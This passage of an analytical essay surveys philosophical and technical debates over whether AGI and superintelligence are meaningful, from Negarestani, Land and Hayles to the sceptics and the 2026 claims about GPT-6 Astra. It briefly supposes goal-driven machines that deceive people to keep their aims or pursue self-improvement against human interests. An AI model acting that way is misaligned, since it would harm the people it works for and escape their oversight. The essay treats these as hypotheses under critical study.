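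On this argument, a maximiser that can question its goal could stop being one, while a maximiser that can't lacks part of general intelligence and is only a powerful optimiser driven to "amass as much reward as possible". Moynihan blames the paperclip story on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to given ends. Under that definition, being intelligent does not lead a machine to examine those ends.

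But a system can be dangerous without meeting Negarestani's standard for intelligence. A machine that designed viruses and never asked why would not be intelligent in his sense, but its viruses could still kill people. Under his definition the maximiser does not count as intelligent, but it is no less capable. The Effective Altruism Forum overview says that he does not engage with arguments about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. That omission weakens his case most on this point.

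The other half of the dilemma, a machine that can revise its aims, isn't safe either, because the machine may not be inclined to revise them. A fraudster can follow every argument against fraud, perhaps state them better than the victims could, and carry on. Negarestani expects the machine to revise its aims in discussion with other rational agents, but those agents might all be machines, and Kanzi, Sue and Matata might agree on something terrible for us. He could answer that a machine is irrational to the extent that it ignores good reasons, which may be true but wouldn't stop the machine from ignoring them.

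A narrower objection survives. The paperclip story assumes that a machine able to bargain with people and deceive them would keep its first goal, and that assumption needs an argument. Whether any goal can go with any level of ability is a separate dispute.

### The case from Nick Land's side

Negarestani's early work followed the philosopher Nick Land, who expects capitalism to produce an intelligence that leaves humanity behind. Le sides with Land and mainly objects that Negarestani mistakes human intelligence for the only kind.

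Land's main example is Bitcoin. A network of computers keeps a public ledger of every payment and rejects any attempt to spend the same coin twice, so nobody has to debate whether a payment is genuine. Land sees this as a procedure that separates the real from the fake without language or discussion, and thinks it works better than discussion because no one's bias can affect the result.

The Bitcoin example does not prove as much as Le needs it to. The ledger settles which coins moved, but not whether the buyer received the car. When Bitcoin's users disagreed about the network's rules in 2017, the protocol could not determine which rules were better. The users argued at length, and some of them split off with a rival currency. Le has a stronger argument that starts from Negarestani's own claim that a general intelligence combines many methods of inquiry. If so, many combinations may be possible,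 and some may not include trading reasons in a shared language.

Le also reports Land's argument that a machine needs intelligence to achieve any goal, so a machine that reflected on this would make greater intelligence its real aim. But a machine can need intelligence as a means without making it the final goal. Land and Negarestani both reject the paperclip maximiser. Negarestani expects a true AGI to be open to argument about its goal, while Land expects it to drop the goal in favour of improving itself, which could still endanger anyone in its way.

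### Cognition without a thinker

Negarestani dislikes talk of "thinking forests" because if everything complex counts as intelligent, the word "intelligent" no longer explains anything. Hayles comes close to such talk. In her 2017 book *Unthought*, she defined cognition as "the process of interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning". In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (2018), she repeats the definition and adds that cognition comes in degrees, with plants near the bottom and humans, other primates and some other mammals near the top.

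Hayles (2019) uses "interpreting" and "meaning" in modest senses in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*. An interpreter must have at least two options, so that it can get things wrong, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food that turns out to be poison. A glacier sliding downhill interprets nothing, because it can't adapt what it does. The meaning of a sign is the change it brings about. A tree has no idea of winter, but the cold means winter to it because falling temperatures lead it to withdraw its sap and drop its leaves.

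Hayles holds that cognition does not require consciousness. She can set herself to wake at five in the morning and does so within a minute or two, so something in her body must keep track of the time while her conscious mind is asleep. She reserves the word "thought" for what consciousness does and counts it as a small part of cognition.

Hayles thinks computers qualify too. The standard objection is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce replies that convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language. Searle concluded that a computer, like the man, doesn't understand what it is processing. Hayles asks instead what information the whole system has. Her example is "Taroko Gorge", a program by the poet Nick Montfort that writes endless nature verse by dropping random words into set patterns. The program has no information about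 what a crag is, but it does have information about which words are nouns, which pattern comes next and how fast the lines should scroll.

She also credits the program with beliefs, desires and intentions, which weakens her account. If a program believes that the screen will respond to its commands, then a thermostat presumably believes that the boiler will. Beliefs attributed this loosely can't help anyone predict which machines will scheme or bargain. The definition is better suited to listing everything that makes a selection in some process than to comparing minds.

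### Cognitive assemblages

Hayles describes a cognitive assemblage as a network of people, other living things and technical devices, together with the energy and materials they use, through which information, interpretations and meanings circulate. Its members change over time, and those that count as cognizers make the choices that let the whole network adapt.

Hayles asks her readers to imagine themselves at a conference in Dubai, feeling independent because they could put down their tablets at any time. But the city stands on sand, and computers help run the water, power, traffic and sewage systems that keep it habitable. "Your supposed autonomy is an epiphenomenon", she writes, meaning a by-product of these systems.

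Hayles's framework suggests that a free-standing superior mind is the wrong thing to study, though she does not attack the idea of superintelligence directly. In 2018 she even cited Bostrom's report that experts gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving this century. Hayles argues that computers develop through their partnerships with people, not by becoming autonomous, and that critics who require autonomy for cognition are wrongly applying biology to machines. What a program can bring about depends on what it is connected to, so the same software might move billions at a bank and have no effect on an unused laptop.

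This is a good reason to look at the network, but it doesn't justify ignoring the network's members. An airliner needs a crew, controllers and mechanics, but the pilot's skill still matters. If one member of a network could outthink all the others, describing it as one cognizer among many would leave out the most important fact.

Hayles had doubts about human autonomy before her work on assemblages. In *When We Became Posthuman* (Hayles and Damiani, 2025), she told Damiani that her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman* tried to describe what the posthuman was turning out to be, not what it should be. Her nightmare in that book was people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories". She describes liberal humanism as the view that each person is a rational individual with free will who owns their own body and labour. She grants that a wage labourer was better off than a serf. But those freedoms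 went to a privileged few, and she cites the scholar Lisa Lowe's argument that middle-class English people owed their leisure to others' servitude on plantations.

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti makes that political point central in *The Posthuman* (2013). She argues that the "Man" of humanism was a standard modelled on European men, not a neutral description of everybody, and that it made women, colonised peoples and animals count for less. She proposes instead a self that is made up of its relations to other people, other species and machines but is still accountable for what it does. On this account, the sovereign human whom superintelligence threatens to displace never existed, and the ideal excluded most people.

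### Automated trading

Markets are where Hayles works the idea out in most detail. Hayles, in *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, an essay from about 2014, starts with two booksellers on Amazon who let programs set their prices for the same book. One program charged 1.27 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 0.998 times the first seller's. Every full round therefore multiplied the price by

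$$1.27 \times 0.998 \approx 1.267.$$

At that rate, about fifty rounds would raise the book's price from 199 dollars to the 23.7 million dollars it reached. Neither seller had chosen that price. If the product of the two numbers had been below 1, the price would have fallen towards zero.

Share trading runs on similar loops, much faster than anyone can follow. On 6 May 2010 the investment firm Waddell & Reed was selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about 4 billion dollars, using a program that aimed to make up 9% of the market's trading volume. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within milliseconds, bought the contracts and resold them to one another at falling prices. These trades raised the volume, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster. At 9%, it would sell 900 contracts if 10,000 changed hands, but 4,500 if traders resold those same contracts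 until the count reached 50,000, even though no new buyer had appeared.

The Dow Jones index fell about 700 points within minutes, and shares in the consulting company Accenture, which normally traded at about 50 dollars, sold for one cent. A five-second halt in trading stopped the loop, and prices recovered almost as quickly.

American regulators blamed the large sale. Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex analyses trading programs, followed 6,483 of the seller's trades and blamed the high-frequency firms for dumping their holdings when prices became volatile. Hayles regards the sale as the trigger and the system as the cause. She relies on the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, who analysed 18,530 ultrafast price swings between 2006 and 2011. In their model, such events become more likely as trading programs use fewer and more similar strategies.

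The network does seem to be the right unit of analysis. None of the programs was superintelligent, and a ranking of their abilities would not have predicted the crash. Some of Hayles's evidence is weaker, though. Nanex found 254 miniature crashes in single stocks in 2006 and 4,065 in 2008, and she attributes the increase to new rules that tied the exchanges together. But the 2008 financial crisis, when prices everywhere swung violently, may also have contributed.

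### Can people lose a share of what they never owned outright?

Hayles's essay suggests that people can lose agency even if they have always shared it with machines. In her account, people and machines traded together until about 1995. Firms then gave the trading to programs, an arrangement in which "humans are deliberately cut out of the circuit" so that the programs can work at their own speed.

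We can't notice such a change without a way to measure each member's share, and the definitions of cognition and of a cognitive assemblage don't provide one. A program may interpret more than it used to without taking anything from anyone. It is more useful to ask, as Hayles does about computer-generated literature, who or what is in control at different points. For the 2010 crash, the answer depends on how much time there was to act.

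| Time available | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | trading programs | bought and resold contracts |
| Seconds | the exchange | halted trading |
| Minutes | traders | switched off their computers |
| Days | regulators | cancelled trades more than 60% away from earlier prices |
| Years | market designers | built IEX, an exchange meant to resist high-frequency tactics |

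So people had lost their say over single trades but could still stop the market, undo some of the damage and change the design. That power was limited, because when traders switched off their machines, fewer buyers remained and prices fell further. However, *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, which draws on Hayles, suggests that traders actively develop their own modes of awareness, and disputes the common picture of technology that affects them without their noticing.

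A more serious loss, lower in the table, would occur if nobody could halt or redesign a system without ruin. Hayles thinks much of our infrastructure is already in that position. She writes that people could not disconnect from the computers that run airports, power grids and water plants for even five minutes without catastrophic loss of life. City dwellers have always depended on farmers without losing their agency, but dependence becomes a loss of agency when withdrawing would do so much harm that people can no longer threaten to withdraw to change how the system runs.

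Hayles's position also requires people to have more agency than the Dubai passage allows. She wants scholars to press for fairness and economic justice in finance, which presumes that someone can act on the advice. In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) blames human arrogance for the ecological crisis but holds that only humans can act on a global scale to prevent collapse. In C21's *N Katherine Hayles*, an account of one of her lectures, she gives our species a choice between relying more on cognitive machines and continually questioning that reliance. People could not make that choice if they were merely a by-product of infrastructure.

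Hayles accepts a version of this point. She told Damiani that when Anna Karenina throws herself under a train, all the bacteria in her body die with her, so Anna must have made the decision as an individual. Hayles holds that people sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as collectives. This view is enough to make sense of people losing a share of their agency, and it is much less radical than the claim that autonomy is a by-product.

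The case is harder for Hayles if the partnership between people and machines ends. Her definition of a cognitive assemblage allows any member to drop out. If machines came to run the mines, power stations and markets by themselves, the network could go on interpreting information and adapting after the last person had left it. Hayles could object that it no longer served fairness or any other human purpose, but that standard would have to come from outside her account of cognition.

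## The view that the terms name nothing definite

Negarestani and Hayles offer rival accounts of intelligence, but other critics deny that general intelligence exists. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

Sceptics about AGI make three separate claims. One is that every mind is specialised, so there is no general intelligence for engineers to build. Another is that "human level" has no fixed meaning. The last is that the term "AGI" carries hidden values and serves the people who use it. Critics often make these claims together, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others. For example, a company could profit from using the term even if it were precise.

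### Is any mind general?

Gopnik argues that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children's minds change fast, which makes them quick learners but poor long-term planners. She expects similar limits in machines and calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

Such trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that intelligence is one quantity. They may limit machines less, though, since an engineer can run a fast learner and a careful planner side by side. The two programs would compete for computing power, but this only raises the cost of running them together.

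The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, criticised the term "general intelligence" more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

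LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper points out that a programmer can fairly easily write software that beats Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, so Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. The paper suggests that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

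Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He answered the chess example by noting that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

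Hassabis defended the concept of AGI without claiming that anyone had built it. A month later, at Davos, he said current systems were "nowhere near" it, Fortune (2026) reported.

His appeal to Turing machines is much weaker than his point about invention. A cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly answer that a mind should be judged by how much it can do with limited time, memory and attention. But they also say that people adapt well only to the sorts of task for which they evolved, which is hard to reconcile with aircraft design. People can solve a very large share of the problems they have cared to set themselves, even though they can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems.

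### What "no free lunch" does and does not show

Both sides of this exchange accept the "no free lunch" theorems about learning and search. Roughly, if every possible problem is equally likely, no method of learning does better on average than any other.

Suppose a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each of three cases, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees the first two answers and predicts the third. One program, the repeater, predicts the same answer if the first two agree and "no" if they differ. A second program, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite of the repeater.

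| How likely the eight rules are | Repeater is right | Contrarian is right |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| "Always yes" and "always no" have a 40% chance each, and the other six share the remaining 20% | 87% | 13% |

The first row is a small case of the theorem. The repeater does well in the second row only because its assumption fits its world. *The Relativity of AGI* correctly concludes that nobody can call a learner good without assuming something about its tasks. This refutes any promise of a machine that would learn well in every conceivable world.

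The theorem doesn't show that people are narrow, or that no machine could surpass them at everything they care about, because it treats all rules as equally likely, which gives almost all the weight to noise. If cases differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million cases and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible rules. Fewer than one in a thousand of those rules has a description even slightly shorter (by more than ten bits) than the full list of its answers. A learner loses nothing by failing on the rest, because they contain no pattern to learn. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula gives simple environments more weight.

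Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task shrinks towards zero. But this assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Someone who learns arithmetic once can use it in bookkeeping, cooking and physics.

LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and could do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Someone would still have to decide what is "important". A machine that met this definition would outperform people at everything they consider important, so most hopes and fears about AGI would apply to it too. LeCun rejects many of those hopes and fears for other reasons, such as his view that intelligence does not bring a wish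 to dominate.

### Human level on which tasks?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), writing in *Science*, describes how researchers' goal has changed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted his colleague Marvin Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight. Researchers then found that folding laundry and fixing plumbing are much harder for machines than chess. Many of them narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks", which excludes physical work.

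Mitchell adds that most cognitive scientists regard intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities suited to a particular way of life, not as an amount that can be turned up or down. Many also doubt that these abilities can be separated from a body and from other people. If they are right, predictions of a machine "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are" mean very little.

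Mitchell also doubts that a machine could easily make itself more intelligent by rewriting its software, since people can't easily re-engineer their brains. This comparison is less convincing because engineers can inspect and copy a program, which people can't do with their brains, and AI systems already help to train other AI systems.

*The Relativity of AGI* turns the complaint about "human level" into mathematics. It treats AGI as a relation between a system $A$ and four other things: a family of tasks, the frequency $\mu$ with which each task comes up, a scoring rule $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ of time, memory and tools. For a finite list of tasks, the system's average score is the sum

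$$\sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau, A, B),$$

which multiplies the score on each task $\tau$ by how often that task comes up. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on writing tasks and 0.40 on household repairs. Its average is 0.895 if nine tasks in ten are writing, but 0.675 if half of them are. With a pass mark of 0.8, it passes in the first case and fails in the second.

The proof that AGI depends on the mix of tasks compares two extreme mixes, one containing only a task at which the system succeeds and the other containing only a task at which it does worse. It therefore establishes that a definition has to specify a mix, but not that choosing between sensible mixes would change whether a system counts as AGI.

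A further claim is that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being AGI, but the theorem behind it is weaker. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, the theorem guarantees a change in status only when tasks the system can't do make up more than 5% of the new mix. A system that never failed on the old mix would still qualify if 1% of the new tasks were impossible for it, but one that already failed on 4.5% could lose its status after a shift of about half a percentage point. The proof of another theorem, which rules out robustness against every kind of disturbance, works only when the tolerated failure rate is zero.

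The last major result is that no program could inspect the code of every possible system and always determine correctly whether it is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which is about programs with no limit on their running time, so the theorem may not apply to systems with the fixed budgets that the definition requires. Even if it does, testers can still try a particular system on randomly drawn tasks. If the system passes all of 300 such tasks, they can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of tasks drawn from the same mix.

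*The Relativity of AGI* concludes that a date for the arrival of AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. Forecasters can and should do this. The problem is much worse for AGI than for superintelligence. If a machine excels at half of all tasks and does very badly at the rest, whether it is above human level depends on how the tasks are weighted. The weighting doesn't matter for a machine that beats every person at every task.

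### Values inside the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is good or desirable, so people with different values will define intelligence differently.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgements even in choices that look technical. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Most tests examine one system by itself, although Bostrom also considered the combined intelligence of whole societies. Many definitions equate intelligence with skill at reaching given goals. The researchers note that this favours machines that carry out their designers' aims over machines that could question those aims.

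Their clearest example concerns the choice of tasks. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so their conclusion implied that these skills were less important than translating or writing code. They did not explain why.

Even a neutral-looking scale may not suit every purpose. Morris and colleagues wanted theirs to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best scale for one of these tasks may not be the best for the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many more people to take part in deciding what machine intelligence should be.

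None of this makes a definition empty. Doctors can disagree about what health is and still measure blood pressure. If someone openly chooses a set of tasks, whether a machine can do them is an ordinary factual question. Values affect which facts people look for and what they feel entitled to conclude from them.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, and that its promise helps executives avoid accountability. They cite the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who suggested not worrying about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says people who warn of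 extinction are also to blame, because they too help sustain the image of AI as supremely powerful.

Hanna and Bender give good reasons to check who benefits from a claim about AGI, but the claim may still be true, since a company can profit from a true forecast as easily as from a false one. They are also too quick to describe a chatbot as good at one thing, predicting words. Legal arguments, proofs and computer programs all consist of words or symbols, so one can infer little from that description about what the chatbot can do.

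### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through public documents. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the announcement delayed. Aguilera Briones reports that OpenAI initially had the authority to decide whether it had achieved AGI.

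The charter's phrase about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" was too loose to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a different threshold. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology until then.

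In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

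The companies changed the terms two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but not an exclusive one. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, gives the share as 20%. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents do not show whether the expert panel still has any role or why the companies dropped the condition.

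The history supports the claim that definitions of AGI can serve interests, but it is weaker evidence that the term can't be made definite. The companies defined AGI by a profit threshold that protected investors. That threshold is fairly precise, and they could have chosen a set of tests instead.

### One claim and five definitions

Aguilera Briones tested how much depends on the choice of definition by judging one claim against five families of definition. The claim, typical of the debate between 2023 and 2025, was that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

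| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "better than people at writing, coding and analysis" | can be true, if everyone accepts the chosen tasks |
| Replacement of paid work | OpenAI's charter | undecided without evidence that machines can replace workers broadly |
| Position on a scale of levels | Morris and colleagues | no, only "emerging" AGI |
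| The full range of human abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | no, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Chollet's definition | no, since the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of the hidden ARC puzzles |

Only the first family could confirm the claim. Aguilera Briones argues that the claim gains prestige from a demanding standard, the well-educated adult, but relies on an easy test. Matching such an adult across the whole range of abilities is much harder than outperforming one on many selected tasks.

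A defender could reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things, since a machine that does most of an educated adult's work hardly needs the same kind of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but he regards it as an argument about which definition should have authority and wants its supporters to make that argument openly.

His result is more a demonstration than a measurement, because he alone selected the definitions, sorted them into families and did the scoring, and he says nobody has yet checked whether other judges would agree. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and later models have solved far more of the same puzzles, so his specific verdicts may be out of date. His main point does not depend on them, because a system with uneven abilities will pass some of these tests before others.

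### Using a vague word, or doing without it

A vague word can still be useful. Someone driving from Chicago to the San Francisco Bay Area can head west for days before having to choose between Oakland and San Jose.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks AI has advanced too far for the term "AGI" to be useful. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when programs could filter spam or read postcodes and do little else, every version of AGI lay in roughly the same direction. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others', so listeners take the term to mean different things. Toner would have retired it in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. She still finds "superintelligence" useful because, although just as fuzzy, it is further away.

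She advises naming the change that matters. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can talk about fully automated AI research. Someone worried about permanent mass unemployment can talk about AI that adapts to new work as well as people do. Someone who fears that machines could dispense with humanity can talk about AI that supplies its own energy and chips, which is close to Roden's idea of disconnection. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also called for clearer milestones in January 2026, while rejecting a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition.

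Restating a claim in this way answers much of the sceptics' case. People can warn about machines that can build their own chips without assuming that general intelligence exists or that "human level" has an agreed meaning. The warning could be false, but people would know what evidence to look for. Vaguer promises look weaker when restated. "AGI will solve climate change" becomes a claim about, say, designing cheaper batteries and persuading governments to shut coal plants, and a machine could be superb at designing batteries without having any power to persuade governments.

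## Do today's systems already count as AGI?

Toner's advice to drop the word has had little effect on the companies. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he thought people might later date AGI's arrival to this model, but he left users to decide whether it met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

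Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang had said much the same in March, months before Astra came out. In his September post, Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test against which their claims could be checked.

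### Arguments that AGI is here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas now explains these abilities by saying that to predict the next word of any text, a model needs to know grammar and also a good deal about whatever the text describes. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He finds no clean separation between language and reasoning in the models, whereas people who lose language through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or compose music.

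This is a good argument that today's systems are broad, but it implies very little about how well they perform. If "AGI" means only that a user can ask a system for almost anything, Agüera y Arcas is right and has been for years. Most other people who use the term also require the system to do what it is asked well.

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, made a more ambitious case in a *Nature* commentary in early 2026. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the commentary's main passages. Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and they grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

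1. We never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge from what they do, what they say and how they solve problems.
2. It would be unfair to demand more of machines.
3. Current models pass for human in conversation and often perform like experts, which is more than we ask of any one person before calling them intelligent.
4. So some machines already have general intelligence.

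They use similar reasoning to answer several objections. A model that acts only when asked is like the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if its answers were accurate. A model without a body is like a brain in a vat, which would still be intelligent. A model that needs far more examples than a child is like a chess master who took ten years to become as good as someone who took one.

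The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that behaviour is never the only evidence. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that a factory makes convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that a human brain produced an answer affects what the answer shows about the mind behind it.

Maudlin meant this as a point about what intelligence is, but it also matters to readers who care only about what a machine can do, because GPT-5's uneven profile showed that a machine's success at one task is weak evidence of its other abilities. It is fair to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, as long as both need the same abilities to qualify.

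Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it biased to include what humans do with their bodies. They could reply that moving about isn't a cognitive task, though plenty of roboticists would disagree. The reply about the chess master has a similar problem, because it simply rejects Chollet's definition, under which the difference between the two players is exactly what matters.

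### What the sceptics find missing

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra, which he has been using, does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint doesn't count against human-level intelligence, since a human-level machine should do what people can do. The second is more serious but hard to test. Axios reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, which looks like some creativity, at least in mathematics.

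Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems lack efficient learning. He thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less and would still reason much better. By this standard, a machine that learned only as well as a person would not count as truly intelligent.

The psychologist Gary Marcus wants proof that a system's abilities are broad before it is called AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes his reply to Huang, whom he accused of trying to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks, and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester, which accepts that AGI is here, objects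 that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The objection seems reasonable, since one task is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

The magazine Information Age asked two Australian academics about Brockman's claim. Toby Walsh expects Astra to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would matter if AGI requires every human ability, but hardly at all if it requires only most of them. Rebecca Johnson argued that OpenAI's own definitions of AGI reveal serious flaws in the claims.

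The AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, published a review of both statements, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), on 10 September. Because Huang and Brockman had not specified a test, the review compares Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, including the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, the levels of Morris and colleagues, and Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks. The results covered some of the abilities these tests require. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), and 41.4% on AutomationBench (a test for AI agents). Nobody had directly tested it on several other required abilities. For Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

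The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just published a proof addressing a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Overall, the review concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The percentages in such a review can't be compared because the tests differ in difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts many benchmarks on a common scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on this scale, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 167.

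### Two scores on one test

Astra's most widely quoted result comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles. Each puzzle is now a small turn-based game without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured Astra at 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

The difference is mostly in memory. A model plays each game through a long series of separate requests. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, only the notes the model writes down carry over from one request to the next, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. The other setup uses OpenAI's own tools, which keep the hidden reasoning between requests and compress the conversation when it grows long.

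The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this explains very little of the gap between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and 35.2% and 96.7% at the lowest.

People keep their train of thought between moves, so the second setup is closer to the human players' conditions. The first setup gives a fairer comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under it. A large gap between the two shows how much of Astra's success depends on software that preserves its reasoning.

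ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. But the action count leaves out everything Astra practised in training, so it captures only part of Chollet's ratio. The games also have fixed rules and goals, which real life lacks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

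Newer models have done better. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Anthropic's November model, which scored 79% in the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's November model, includes ARC Prize's figures.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
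| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | does not apply |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score, but Fable 5.2 is ahead when both models play under the same conditions.

### Work that an employer would accept

Much paid work is harder to grade than a game with a fixed goal, so Epoch AI has been trying to automate its own employees' work. It gives models tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and lets the models gather context and use tools. Graders check the results by hand against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Epoch could safely hand a task over only if the model's work scored 100%.
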